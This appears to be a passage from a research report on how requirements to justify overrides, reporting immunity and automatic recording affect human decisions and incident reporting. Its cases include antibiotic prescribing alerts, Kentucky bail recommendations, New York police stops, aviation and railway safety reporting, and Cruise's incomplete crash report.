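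Oversight would then depend more on inspections, which the NRC is reducing. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the agency voted in March 2026 for a leaner system. Together with other recent and proposed changes, this cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%. The cut may not affect the follow-up of scrams, but it makes Riti's reliance on inspectors harder to accept without knowing which inspections will remain.

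The NRC has responded cautiously. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) records that the agency "acknowledged receipt" of the proposal at a meeting in April. The agency had planned a comprehensive review of its indicators but had since decided to consider them case by case. In July the status of the industry's proposals was still on the agenda for another oversight meeting (NRC, 2026).

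## Having to give a written reason for each override

The NRC never measured whether its count made reactor operators hesitate, but medical researchers have run randomised trials of a similar requirement, that doctors type a reason before prescribing a drug against the computer's advice. The system stores the advice, the decision and the reason, so researchers can compare how often doctors override the advice with and without the requirement. Courts and police forces have introduced comparable rules, and their records show whether people who had to explain their decisions also made better ones.

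### Antibiotics for a cold

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and similar infections, even though antibiotics do nothing for a cold. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the plan for the largest trial on this subject, starts from the idea that many of these doctors already know the guidelines. If so, teaching the guidelines again will achieve little, but making doctors explain their prescriptions might help more.

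*How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, a review of such experiments, describes an alert that appeared when a doctor ordered an antibiotic. It summarised the guideline for the diagnosis she had entered and prompted her to justify the prescription in her own words, with a notice that other clinicians would be able to read her answer in the patient's record. If she left the box empty, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If she cancelled the order, she did not have to write anything. The alert did not appear for patients whose chronic illnesses exempted them from the guideline.

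Persell and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, first tried this in a small trial. They randomly assigned primary care clinicians to any combination of three measures: having to justify prescriptions in writing, seeing a list of suggested alternatives to antibiotics, and being compared with their peers. Prescribing for infections that do not call for antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2% of visits in a year across all the clinicians, but none of the three measures had a significant effect on this rate. Clinicians who did not have to justify their prescriptions evidently improved about as much as those who did. All of them had taken a course on the guidelines beforehand and knew that researchers were watching, which may explain part of the fall.

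The trial was also too small to rule out a real effect. The review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* gives an odds ratio of 0.98 for the pilot (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.29). An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so the data were compatible with the odds of an antibiotic being prescribed falling by more than half or more than doubling.

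Meeker and colleagues published the larger trial in JAMA in 2016. They used the same three measures but randomised whole practices, so everyone in a practice worked under the same rules. According to the review, inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more when clinicians had to justify their prescriptions than when they didn't (confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). That is about 70 fewer prescriptions per 1,000 visits for infections that don't need antibiotics, or 29 fewer at the low end of the interval.

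This study is the best evidence that having to explain an override makes people override less. Its design separates the effect of having to give a reason from the effect of the suggested alternatives, because some practices had one without the other. It does not separate the effect of having to give a reason from that of the guideline summary in the same alert. The doctors had just studied the guidelines, so the summary contained little that was new to them, but it may have worked as a reminder. Only a trial that showed some doctors the summary without asking them for a reason could determine how much of the 7 points came from the summary and how much from having to give a reason.

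A doctor could also avoid the question by entering a different diagnosis. If many doctors had relabelled colds as sinusitis, for which antibiotics are sometimes appropriate, the prescribing rate for sinusitis should have risen. In the pilot, the rate for sinusitis and sore throats fell from 50.3% to 44.7%, which is some evidence against widespread relabelling.

The result may not carry over to other recommendations, because this guideline is unusually reliable. The researchers picked diagnoses that don't call for antibiotics and exempted patients who might need them anyway, so few of the remaining overrides can have been justified. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of trials with children, found more consistent reductions in prescribing from accountability and feedback than from digital tools used alone. In that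 field too, doctors mostly err by prescribing too much.

### An alert that was almost impossible to override

Warfarin thins the blood, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen its effect enough to cause bleeding. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that came close to blocking doctors from ordering the two together. The alert changed what doctors prescribed, but the researchers stopped the study early because some patients had to wait for treatment. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, reports clinically important delays for four patients who needed treatment immediately.

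Those four patients needed the override, but their doctors faced the same obstacle as a colleague who had overlooked the interaction. In the model of the takeover threshold, the obstacle made acting so difficult that even well-founded interventions became slow. The harm also fell on the patients, who had no say in how difficult the alert should be to override.

The alert may have prevented bleeding in other patients, so the delays for four patients do not prove that it did more harm than good. But a hospital can easily trace a delay to an alert, while it cannot identify the patients who would have bled without one. It might therefore drop a strict alert that was saving lives on balance, or keep a mild one whose harm to each patient is too small to notice.

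In a possible case of the second kind from the same review, surgical infections increased after one hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery. The increase could have had other causes, but it shows why a trial should track patients' health as well as what doctors prescribe. Nearly all the studies in the review reported better prescribing, and most of those that examined patients' health also found a benefit.

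### Reasons that nobody reads

Typing a reason takes a few seconds, which matters little once a day. But suppose a doctor overrides 50 of the 60 alerts she gets each day and spends 15 seconds justifying each override. She then spends more than 12 minutes a day on explanations, many of them for trivial warnings, and will soon find the shortest text that the system accepts.

In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, a study of a Japanese university hospital, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) warn that too many alerts can lead clinicians to override important ones as well as unimportant ones. A password makes the doctor pause, but it leaves no record of her reasoning. A free-text box can also fail to record it if she types only "ok" or a full stop.

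The drop in prescribing measured in the antibiotic trials doesn't depend on whether the reasons were good. A doctor who dislikes writing a reason that her colleagues can read may decide not to prescribe, and this lowers the prescribing rate even if the reasons from those who do prescribe are worthless. A hospital that wants to learn from the reasons, for instance to find out where its guideline is wrong, has to compare a sample of them with the patients' records, preferably using reviewers who don't know what the doctor typed.

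Listing a hospital's most common override reasons is an easy way to check whether doctors rely on stock phrases, as companies did in California's disengagement reports. But a repeated reason can be true. If a hundred patients have taken two drugs together for years without trouble, "patient tolerates combination" is the right reason for each of them. That reason also suggests that the alert should stop appearing for those patients.

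An explanation can also be accurate but misleading about how someone decided. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts that use risk scores. The judges invoked the scores selectively, to legitimise punitive decisions that eased the pressures of heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge who cites a score when it supports detention and leaves it out when it doesn't may write nothing false in any single case. The pattern appears only when someone reviews all of that judge's cases together, including those that don't mention the score.

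### Two words on the telephone

Overriding a recommendation was easier in Kentucky's courts than in any hospital. After an arrest, a court employee phones a judge and describes the case, and within minutes the judge decides whether the defendant must post money to be released. Since June 2011, state law has recommended release without money for anyone with a low or moderate score on a checklist that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be rearrested. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), saying "flight risk" to the employee on the phone was enough.

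Judges often used this freedom. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overriding the recommendation about two times out of three. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases, while others almost never did. If every judge had always followed it, the share of these defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. Instead it rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its original level.

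Judges' decisions changed more than the release rate. Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law, using high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as the control group. Judges became 15 percentage points more likely to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, from a baseline of 31%. The two results are compatible because a defendant who can pay gets out with or without money bail. Stevenson and Doleac also followed the release rate for longer. The Intercept (2020) reported a similar early rise of 13 points in releases without bail, which had eroded by 2016.

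Some of the change could have come from the score, because the law also required judges to consider it. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the boundary between moderate and high risk, where a single point on the checklist changes the label. Before the law, those just below were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. The label accounted for some of this gap, and a difference in earlier felony convictions may have accounted for the rest. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The new recommendation accounted for most or all of the 6.2-point increase. Some of it may have come from judges consulting the risk level more often, since they had apparently done so in only about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for this gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, on a base of 16%.

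That separates the score from the recommendation, but the duty to give a reason took effect on the same day as the recommendation and applied to the same defendants. Albright attributes the effect to blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can say that the law recommended the release. Judges in New York City, where lawmakers had also tried to reform bail, routinely told their courts that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

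The duty to explain would push decisions in the same direction. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when this costs the judge less than release would. With a term r added for having to give a reason, the condition becomes

P(detained) × c(detention) + r < P(misconduct) × c(blame)

Suppose a defendant has a 40% chance of staying in jail under money bail, which the judge would count as a burden of 10, and a 10% chance of misconduct if released, which the judge would count as a burden of 50 because of the blame. The expected burden is 4 for money bail and 5 for release, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to release removes a quarter of the blame, the expected burden of release falls to 3.75 and the judge releases the defendant. If the blame stays the same but having to give a reason for setting money bail adds a burden of 1.5, the total for money bail rises to 5.5 and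 the judge again releases the defendant. Researchers can't tell from the court records which of these happened.

Blame seems the more likely cause, because giving a two-word reason by telephone takes almost no effort and nobody could easily prove the reason wrong. Kentucky could test this by keeping the recommendation everywhere and dropping the requirement to give a reason in some randomly chosen counties. If judges in those counties overrode the recommendation no more often than before, the requirement had not been discouraging overrides.

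### Whether the overrides were any good

Reducing overrides improves decisions only if most of the overrides were mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the judges they studied made worse bail decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had chosen at random. A rule that discouraged all overrides would have improved most of these judges' decisions, but it would also have discouraged the other 10%, who may have known something the algorithm did not.

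Requiring judges to explain their overrides could in theory distinguish the two groups, since a judge with useful information has something to write down. This is difficult with bail because a mistaken release becomes public when the defendant commits a crime, but no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have been safe to release. A judge can therefore give "flight risk" as a reason for years without learning how often it was false.

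More public attention doesn't seem to solve this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely, just before the election, to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their old habits soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the judges apparently chose no better when they overrode less, as one would expect if they were protecting themselves. Voters, like the managers of some test drivers, had made their preference clear in advance, and the laboratory experiments suggest that accountability helps least in that situation.

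### A comparison with police stops

The clearest evidence on whether people choose better when they have to explain themselves comes from outside automation. New York police officers can stop and question someone they suspect of a crime, and sometimes search them. Until 2013, officers recorded each stop on a form made up mostly of tick boxes. They were also supposed to write details in a notebook, but they did not have to hand the notes in. On 5 March 2013, the chief of patrol ordered them to write down the reasons for each stop and give their supervisors a copy after every shift.

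*Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (Mummolo, 2018) analyzed about 830,000 stops for suspected illegal weapons between 2008 and 2015. Before the order, officers found a weapon in about 3.5% of these stops, a rate that had been stable for years. On the day of the order, the rate rose by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. Officers had no time to adjust beforehand because the order came unexpectedly, one day after lawyers suing the city had asked for the same reform.

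The rate rose because officers made fewer stops. Most estimates put the immediate drop at between 50 and 120 weapon stops a day, although the smallest estimates are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The number of weapons found did not change detectably. For example, if officers make 300 stops a day and find weapons in 3.5% of them, they find 10.5 weapons. If they then make 100 fewer stops, all of which would have found nothing, they still find 10.5 weapons, but in 5.25% of their stops.

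Officers were already making fewer stops in 2012, as controversy over the practice grew, but the share of stops that led to a find stayed about the same, so they must have been dropping productive and unproductive stops alike. Having to give a written reason seems to have changed which stops they made as well as how many. Officers who have seen the outline of a gun can write that down, but they may let someone walk on if they can say only that the person looked nervous.

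Officers could have produced the same pattern if they had started leaving fruitless stops out of the file or recording them under another suspected crime. Mummolo checked for both. Relabelling should have increased stops for some suspected crimes, but stops for every kind declined. The improvement was also nearly the same among officers in uniform, who are easier to identify and would risk more by hiding a stop. Neither check is conclusive, but few studies of reporting duties have tested this carefully whether people reported honestly.

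Mummolo interviewed six officers who had worked under the order, and several described it as a sign that supervisors were now looking for mistakes. "They're really watching us now," one remembered thinking. On this account, the written reasons mattered because supervisors would read them. An order to keep better notes that supervisors wouldn't read might have had no effect. Officers had long been under such an order, and the lawyers suing the city said they frequently ignored it.

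The finding that officers recovered no fewer weapons is less certain than the rise in the rate. One of Mummolo's estimates is that they found about one fewer weapon a day, with a margin of error that includes a drop of five a day. Officers found far fewer weapons in later years, though a court ruling, a new mayor and a new police commissioner could all have contributed. Homicides did not increase. The reform did not remove the racial disparities in how often stops turned up evidence.

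A needless police stop takes an innocent person's time and dignity but has little effect on the officer, so requiring a written reason can correct a habit of stopping too many people. A needless takeover by a test driver, however, harms hardly anyone. If she gives up the 100 takeovers she finds hardest to justify, missing the few that were necessary may do far more harm than skipping the rest prevents.

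### When a jury reads the disagreement

A written reason can remain on record for years after the decision. If a patient sues, the record will show that the computer raised an alarm and that the doctor dismissed it. Researchers have recently begun to ask members of the public how they would judge a radiologist in that position.

In one such experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something. One patient had bleeding in the brain, and the other had an abnormality in the chest and died after a delay in treatment (Medicine@Brown, 2025). Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist responsible if an AI system had detected what the radiologist missed. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that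 missing something the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without any AI.

Jurors in these experiments see only the cases in which the radiologist was wrong, not the many false alarms that the same radiologist correctly dismissed. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans and only ten show real bleeding. A radiologist who always agrees with it will report 90 healthy people as ill, while one who dismisses the 90 false alarms and one real bleed will miss one patient. In court, the second radiologist looks careless because the only dismissal anyone discusses is the bad one. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong should help them see this, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that it softened their judgement.

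How the radiologist reached the disagreement also matters. In a later experiment, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had dismissed an AI's warning of a brain bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions. A second reading is visible evidence of care, but according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), the researchers did not examine why jurors reacted this way.

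A written reason might protect the radiologist in the same way, because it shows that the radiologist considered the warning before dismissing it. It might also give the patient's lawyer a sentence to attack. The reported experiments varied what the radiologist did and what the AI found, but didn't test adding an explanation to the record, so its effect is still a guess. A brief, specific note like "flagged area is an old calcification, unchanged since 2023" would probably help more than "disagree with AI".

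None of this shows that radiologists have started deferring to the AI. The jurors were reacting to a hypothetical case, and most radiology malpractice suits never reach trial, as AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* notes. But doctors can still fear being sued. Albright cites a school therapist who found it hard to imagine sending a child home after a program had rated the child high risk. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail killed someone, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail had not been consistent with the man's risk assessment.

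This kind of fear discourages sound overrides as much as poor ones. A radiologist who is almost certain that a flag is false knows that if she agrees with it, she will never be taken to court for missing a bleed. The needless follow-up scan does her no harm, and she does not have to defend the written record of her agreement.

### What it costs to explain a good decision

These cases differ in how much harder it is to justify a poor override than a sound one. An example with invented numbers shows how the kind of requirement changes the result. Suppose doctors would make 100 poor overrides and 100 sound ones if they never had to explain them. A doctor makes an override only if it is worth more to her than the trouble it causes. The poor ones are worth between 1 and 5 to her, spread evenly, and the sound ones between 3 and 13, because she feels more strongly about them.

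| Requirement | Cost of a poor override | Cost of a sound override | Poor ones prevented | Sound ones prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few words that nobody checks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A tedious step, the same for everyone | 5 | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| An alert that almost blocks the order | 8 | 8 | 100 | 50 |
| A reason that an informed colleague reads | 5 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| The same, with fear of a lawsuit | 9 | 7 | 100 | 40 |

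Kentucky's rule resembles a requirement to write a few words that nobody checks, the warfarin alert resembles one that almost blocks the order, and the antibiotic alert is closest to one where a colleague reads the reason. A doctor with a good reason can type it in a moment, while one who is prescribing out of habit has to invent something or admit in the patient's record that she has no reason. That difference disappears if colleagues stop reading the reasons, because both doctors can then type filler.

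It also disappears when a sound decision is hard to put into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before any measurement shows it, and a test driver may take the wheel because a cyclist "looked wrong". If reviewers accept only reasons they can verify, the nurse and the driver will find their best interventions the hardest to defend. A form for takeovers should therefore treat "I was not sure what the car would do" as a complete answer. Uncertainty would be a poor reason for a doctor to prescribe antibiotics for a cold, because the doctor has time to look things up and risks little by waiting.

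Most such rules also require a reason only when the person disagrees with the machine. Someone who accepts a recommendation writes nothing, so agreeing is easier, even for a supervisor who suspects an error. A hospital could ask doctors for a reason in a random one in twenty of the cases where they accepted the advice. Agreeing would still be easier, but the hospital would get its first sample of cases where doctors should have overridden the advice and didn't.

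## Getting events into the file: protection, automatic recording and audit

A hospital's prescribing system can detect every override and prompt the user for a reason. Other events are easier to keep quiet about, because an air traffic controller who lets two aircraft pass too close, or a train crew that damages a switch, may be the only people who know. A regulator can't tell from the reports it receives how many events went unreported. To find out, it needs a second record of the same events, made by a machine or by somebody else.

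### Estimating what nobody reported

Completeness is the share of reportable events that appear in the reports. One way to estimate it is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later see how many fish in a new catch carry a mark. For test cars, the two catches could be the events that a recorder flags (n₁) and those that drivers report (n₂). If m events appear on both lists, the estimated total is

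N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the recorder flags 80 events, drivers report 50, and 40 appear on both lists, so drivers reported half of the flagged events. If they also reported half of the events the recorder missed, their 50 reports cover half of all events, and the total is about 100. The two lists together contain 90 different events, so about ten are on neither list. Allowing for chance, the total is probably between 90 and 110.

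The method assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that drivers are just as likely to report an event whether or not the recorder has flagged it. This is often false, because the recorder is more likely to flag a violent swerve than a mild one, and drivers are more likely to report it. Suppose there are 100 severe events and 100 mild ones. The recorder flags 80 of the severe events and 20 of the mild ones, while drivers report 60 and 10. If the lists are independent within each group, they share 48 severe events and 2 mild ones. The formula then gives 100 × 70 / 50, or 140 events instead of 200, and drivers seem to have reported 50% of events when they reported 35%. An auditor who applies the formula to severe and mild events separately correctly estimates 100 of each.

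Other problems push the estimate up. Drivers may not bother to report events they know the recorder has caught, which shrinks the overlap. An auditor may mistake one event for two because the clocks differ. False alarms also raise the estimate. If 20 of the recorder's 80 flags were false, it caught only 60 real events, the estimated total falls to 75, and the drivers reported two thirds of them.

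Neither list will include a missed takeover if the car recovered without any sudden movement. Capture-recapture can estimate how many events both lists missed, but only if every event had some chance of appearing on each list.

By the same reasoning, an auditor who starts from a company's filed reports can find wrong details but not missing events. California's DMV can now do this kind of check by asking for camera footage of a reported failure. To find the missing events, the DMV would have to pick takeovers at random from the cars' own logs, decide which were reportable, and look for those in the reports. If 160 out of 200 reportable takeovers were in the reports, completeness would be about 80%, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points. INPO's evaluators did something similar when they compared a nuclear plant's defective equipment with its maintenance records.

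### Denmark's bargain with its controllers

In 2000, Danish aviation organisations worried that air traffic controllers were not reporting losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. The controllers feared punishment, especially when the mistake was partly their own. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), based on an article by the head of incident investigation at the country's air traffic control provider, describes the law that Parliament introduced in 2001 in response. Controllers, pilots and mechanics must report certain events and can be fined if they don't. In return, nobody may prosecute or discipline them for what they report, and anyone who breaks the confidentiality of a report commits an offence.

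A controller has 72 hours to file. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse, and the employer can still order retraining or withdraw a controller's certification if safety requires it. When a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the law protects the controller only if the controller reports it too. The pilot and the controller therefore each have a reason to report anything the other may have noticed.

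The number of reports rose quickly. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, gives an increase of more than 75% in flight operations reports over the old system. The authorities received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Roughly 870 of these (about 24%) concerned air traffic control and described a type of event that people had not previously reported. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official of the Danish regulator, gives an average of about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007.

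This rise is unlikely to mean that flying had become more dangerous. Christensen also described an earlier fall in reports, after reporters lost their confidentiality. In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal the contents of reports, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. Both the fall and the rise followed a change in legal protection, and Danish flying can hardly have become twice as safe in two years and then much more dangerous when the new law took effect.

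The Danish figures do not show how complete reporting became, because neither document compares the reports with an independent record such as radar data. A 75% increase could mean that completeness rose from 20% to 35%, or from 50% to 88%. The law also introduced the duty to report, confidentiality and immunity together, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed.

A Dutch case provides better evidence on the fear of prosecution. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off in Amsterdam because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but did not punish them. According to Moxon, a journalist writing in FlightGlobal, incident reports from controllers then fell by 50%. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, later concluded that air traffic safety in Europe had improved in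 every respect except the reporting and sharing of incidents. In FlightGlobal, a Eurocontrol director blamed that exception on most countries' lack of legal protection for people who report incidents.

Counts become more useful once reporting is steady. Christensen's figures for runway incursions (aircraft or vehicles on a runway where they should not be) in Danish private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 in the following years. The regulator had launched a campaign about the problem in autumn 2002, so the rise may reflect greater awareness. The fall is more likely to be real because the total number of reports stayed high, though private pilots may have lost interest in reporting while everyone else kept reporting.

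Air traffic controllers direct aircraft themselves instead of supervising a machine that does so. But after a mistake, they must decide, like a test driver after a near miss, whether reporting it will harm them more than staying silent. The Danish figures concern only that decision and don't show whether immunity changed how controllers kept aircraft apart.

### A waiver for pilots who report

The United States built its system after an airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington in December 1974, killing 92 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried to collect reports itself for about a year, with little success. In 1976 it handed the work to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else to report too.

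A pilot who reports a mistake can also avoid the penalty for it. According to NASA (2021), the violation must have been inadvertent, involved no crime or accident and not revealed a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation on record in the previous five years and have sent the report within ten days. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. AIN's *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (2007) adds that pilots can use the waiver only once in five years but can file as many reports as they like.

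The waiver is worth most to pilots who expect the FAA to find out anyway. If a violation would bring a penalty of 100 and the FAA has a 50% chance of discovering it, the waiver is worth 50 to the pilot. If nobody else noticed the mistake and the chance is 1%, the waiver is worth only 1, which may not be enough to justify filling in the form. Pilots therefore have more reason to report events that are likely to appear in other records. Like the violent swerves, this violates the independence assumption, so a capture-recapture estimate would make the reports look more complete than they are.

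### Close calls on the railways

Such a system was harder to introduce on American railways. Injured workers can get compensation from their employer only if they prove it was negligent, so each side has a financial reason to blame the other. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, studied a programme that the Federal Railroad Administration modelled partly on the aviation system. Crews at four sites could report "close calls" to an outside body, which removed names and passed the reports to a team of workers, managers and government inspectors. The team looked for causes and proposed remedies.

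The programme also protected workers from discipline for some mistakes, such as damaging a switch by running a train through it when it was wrongly set. Interviewees at the second site said that crews had sometimes tried to repair damaged switches themselves without telling managers. They didn't always do it correctly, and the next train could derail. With the new protection, crews told managers, who had the switch repaired at once. This evidence comes from interviews rather than measurements, but it is a rare account of people acting differently because they no longer feared a report.

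Ranney and colleagues also compared derailments at each site.

| Site | Comparison | Change in derailments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before and after, with another site on the same railway | Down 41%; no significant change at the other site |
| 2 | Months of high and low use of the programme | Down 30% |
| 3 | Before and after | Down 20%, not statistically significant |
| 4 | Before and after, with areas outside the programme | Down 32%; down 40% outside the programme |

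The first site's result is the strongest because it has a comparison site and covers more than eight years. But before the remedies began, the first site had more than twice as many derailments caused by human error, relative to traffic, as the comparison site, so it had more room to improve with or without the programme.

At the second site, a month counted as "high use" if it brought at least one report of a run-through switch. Months with many damaged switches should produce more reports and also more derailments, so this definition probably makes the programme look less effective than it was. But nearly all the low-use months came before the programme started, so the result is close to a simple before-and-after comparison, and the site had no comparison group. Ranney and colleagues adjusted for snow and estimated that the fall would have been close to 50% if the winters had not become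 worse.

A count can also rise while safety improves, as happened at the first site. In the railway's own records, incidents in a category made up mainly of run-through switches rose from 0.3 to 2.8 a month because staff had begun to track them, while derailments became rarer. A manager who looked only at the incident count would have thought crews were making nine times as many mistakes.

Discipline hearings at the third site fell by 39%, but the programme waives discipline, so hearings would fall even if workers broke just as many rules. For the same reason, Ranney and colleagues refused to use withdrawals of drivers' certification to measure speeding. They estimated that having fewer hearings still saved $890,000.

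The fourth site had more than three times as many reports per worker as any other, yet its reports had no detectable effect on safety. Workers there distrusted management and treated a report as a "get out of jail free" card, often leaving out the details that might have explained the event. Nobody measured what share of events was reported at each site, and the fourth may well have had the highest. A regulator that judged reporting systems only by the number of reports would have chosen this site as the model for the others.

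*Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) examined the programme after it had spread to more railways. Participating railways sometimes had lower accident rates than others, but not consistently, and other safety measures could have caused the difference. Reports fell by 64% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic cut train services and many experienced employees left. The drop is weak evidence about how honestly employees reported, because fewer trains meant fewer chances for something to go wrong.

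Reports that lacked detail also remained a problem. NASA phones the people who send them, but only 50 to 60% respond. Multer and colleagues heard several possible reasons, including a lack of trust and calls coming from an unknown number.

Formal protection does little if workers don't trust it. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial of confidential reporting for train crews at three terminals of a large freight railway. Many crew members doubted that their reports would stay confidential or that they would be protected from discipline. The railway had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year and had planned this one to last twelve months. It introduced the programme over two days, between jobs, so anyone off work on those days missed the explanation. The evaluators expected trust to grow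 as workers saw colleagues report mistakes without being punished, which takes longer than a short trial allows.

### Abandoning a landing

A go-around, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away for another attempt, resembles a test driver's takeover. Airlines set limits for speed, height and rate of descent that an aircraft must meet by a certain point in its approach. An approach outside these limits is unstable, and the pilot is supposed to go around. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, reported in 2017 that pilots go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

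Airlines with a no-fault policy promise not to blame pilots for going around, but a pilot may still have to file a report or answer questions about it. This could deter some go-arounds, but the 97% figure is not evidence that it does. Pilots may also continue because they think they can correct the approach in time, or because most earlier unstable approaches ended safely. Going around also takes time and fuel and has its own risks.

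Airlines are well placed to test whether compulsory reports discourage pilots from going around, because flight recorders also capture the unstable approaches that pilots continue. An airline could drop the report for a randomly chosen group of pilots and compare how often the two groups go around from an unstable approach. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that rate from 3% to 4%, it would need about 5,300 unstable approaches in each group. If 3.5% of approaches are unstable, that is about 150,000 landings per group, which is feasible for a large airline.

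The same recorders might discourage pilots from flying by hand. Software that searches flight data for deviations will probably find more in manual flight than when the autopilot is on, so a pilot who wants a clean record may leave the autopilot on and get less practice. This is plausible, but a count of deviations cannot confirm it. An airline would have to compare how much time its pilots spent flying by hand before and after monitoring began, on the same routes and aircraft, and allow for changes in its own advice on when to use the autopilot.

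### When software reports the error

American air traffic controllers gained more protection and came under more automatic monitoring within a short time. AeroSafety World (2007), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, quoted a union official who said that the FAA's air traffic organisation practised "a blame and punishment culture", and the agency's deputy head, who insisted that its safety culture was very strong. Two years later the FAA removed controllers' names from its error reports to encourage reporting, according to AIN's *FAA Changes Controller Error Reporting* (2009). Managers at the controller's own facility would still know who was involved, so they could arrange training.

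Reported controller errors rose by more than 50% between fiscal years 2009 and 2010. The FAA attributed most of the increase to new voluntary and automated reporting programmes. Government auditors found in *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) that better reporting did not explain all of it.

The FAA's explanation is possible, since reports would rise by half with no change in safety if the share of errors reported went from 40% to 60%. But the annual totals can't confirm it. Looking separately at facilities where software already detected errors before 2009 would help test it. If their counts also rose, while the software and the definition of an error stayed the same, controllers there probably made more errors.

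An agency that gets more complete reports may also have to explain a higher number of reported errors to the public. The magazine Flying complained that a newspaper story about the increase mentioned the new reporting policy only in its last paragraph. Flying did not dismiss the errors, one of which had brought two airliners within 50 feet of each other in cloud.

Automatic detection may also change how controllers work. If software flags every pair of aircraft less than five miles apart, a controller may leave seven miles instead of six to be safe. For a line of aircraft flying at 420 knots, this reduces the flow from 70 an hour to 60. The extra mile gives more time to correct a mistake, but it also causes delays. The error totals can't show whether controllers did this, because a 50% rise could have been larger without the extra spacing. Radar recordings from before and after the software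 arrived would show the actual distances.

Software can measure the distance between two aircraft, but people still decide which distances count as errors. The FAA once spent 18 months developing a new way to decide this, and some losses of separation no longer counted as a result. Officials told FlightGlobal that the old process had been subjective and that the change would let them concentrate on serious errors. The controllers' union said the change merely made the agency look safer. Companies testing self-driving cars in California make a similar choice when they classify takeovers, and they still have to make it when takeovers are logged automatically.

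### Cruise's incomplete crash report

A regulator can also punish those who file false or incomplete reports. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its initial reports to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA.

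In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November, in a settlement with the Justice Department, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. California had suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, which probably hurt its business far more than either payment.

The case concerned a crash rather than an intervention, and nobody was in the car to take over, so it doesn't show whether penalties change a supervisor's behaviour. The crash also left evidence that most takeovers don't, including an injured woman, emergency workers and video from the car. If a company leaves a takeover out of its reports and nobody was hurt, the only evidence may be in its own files.

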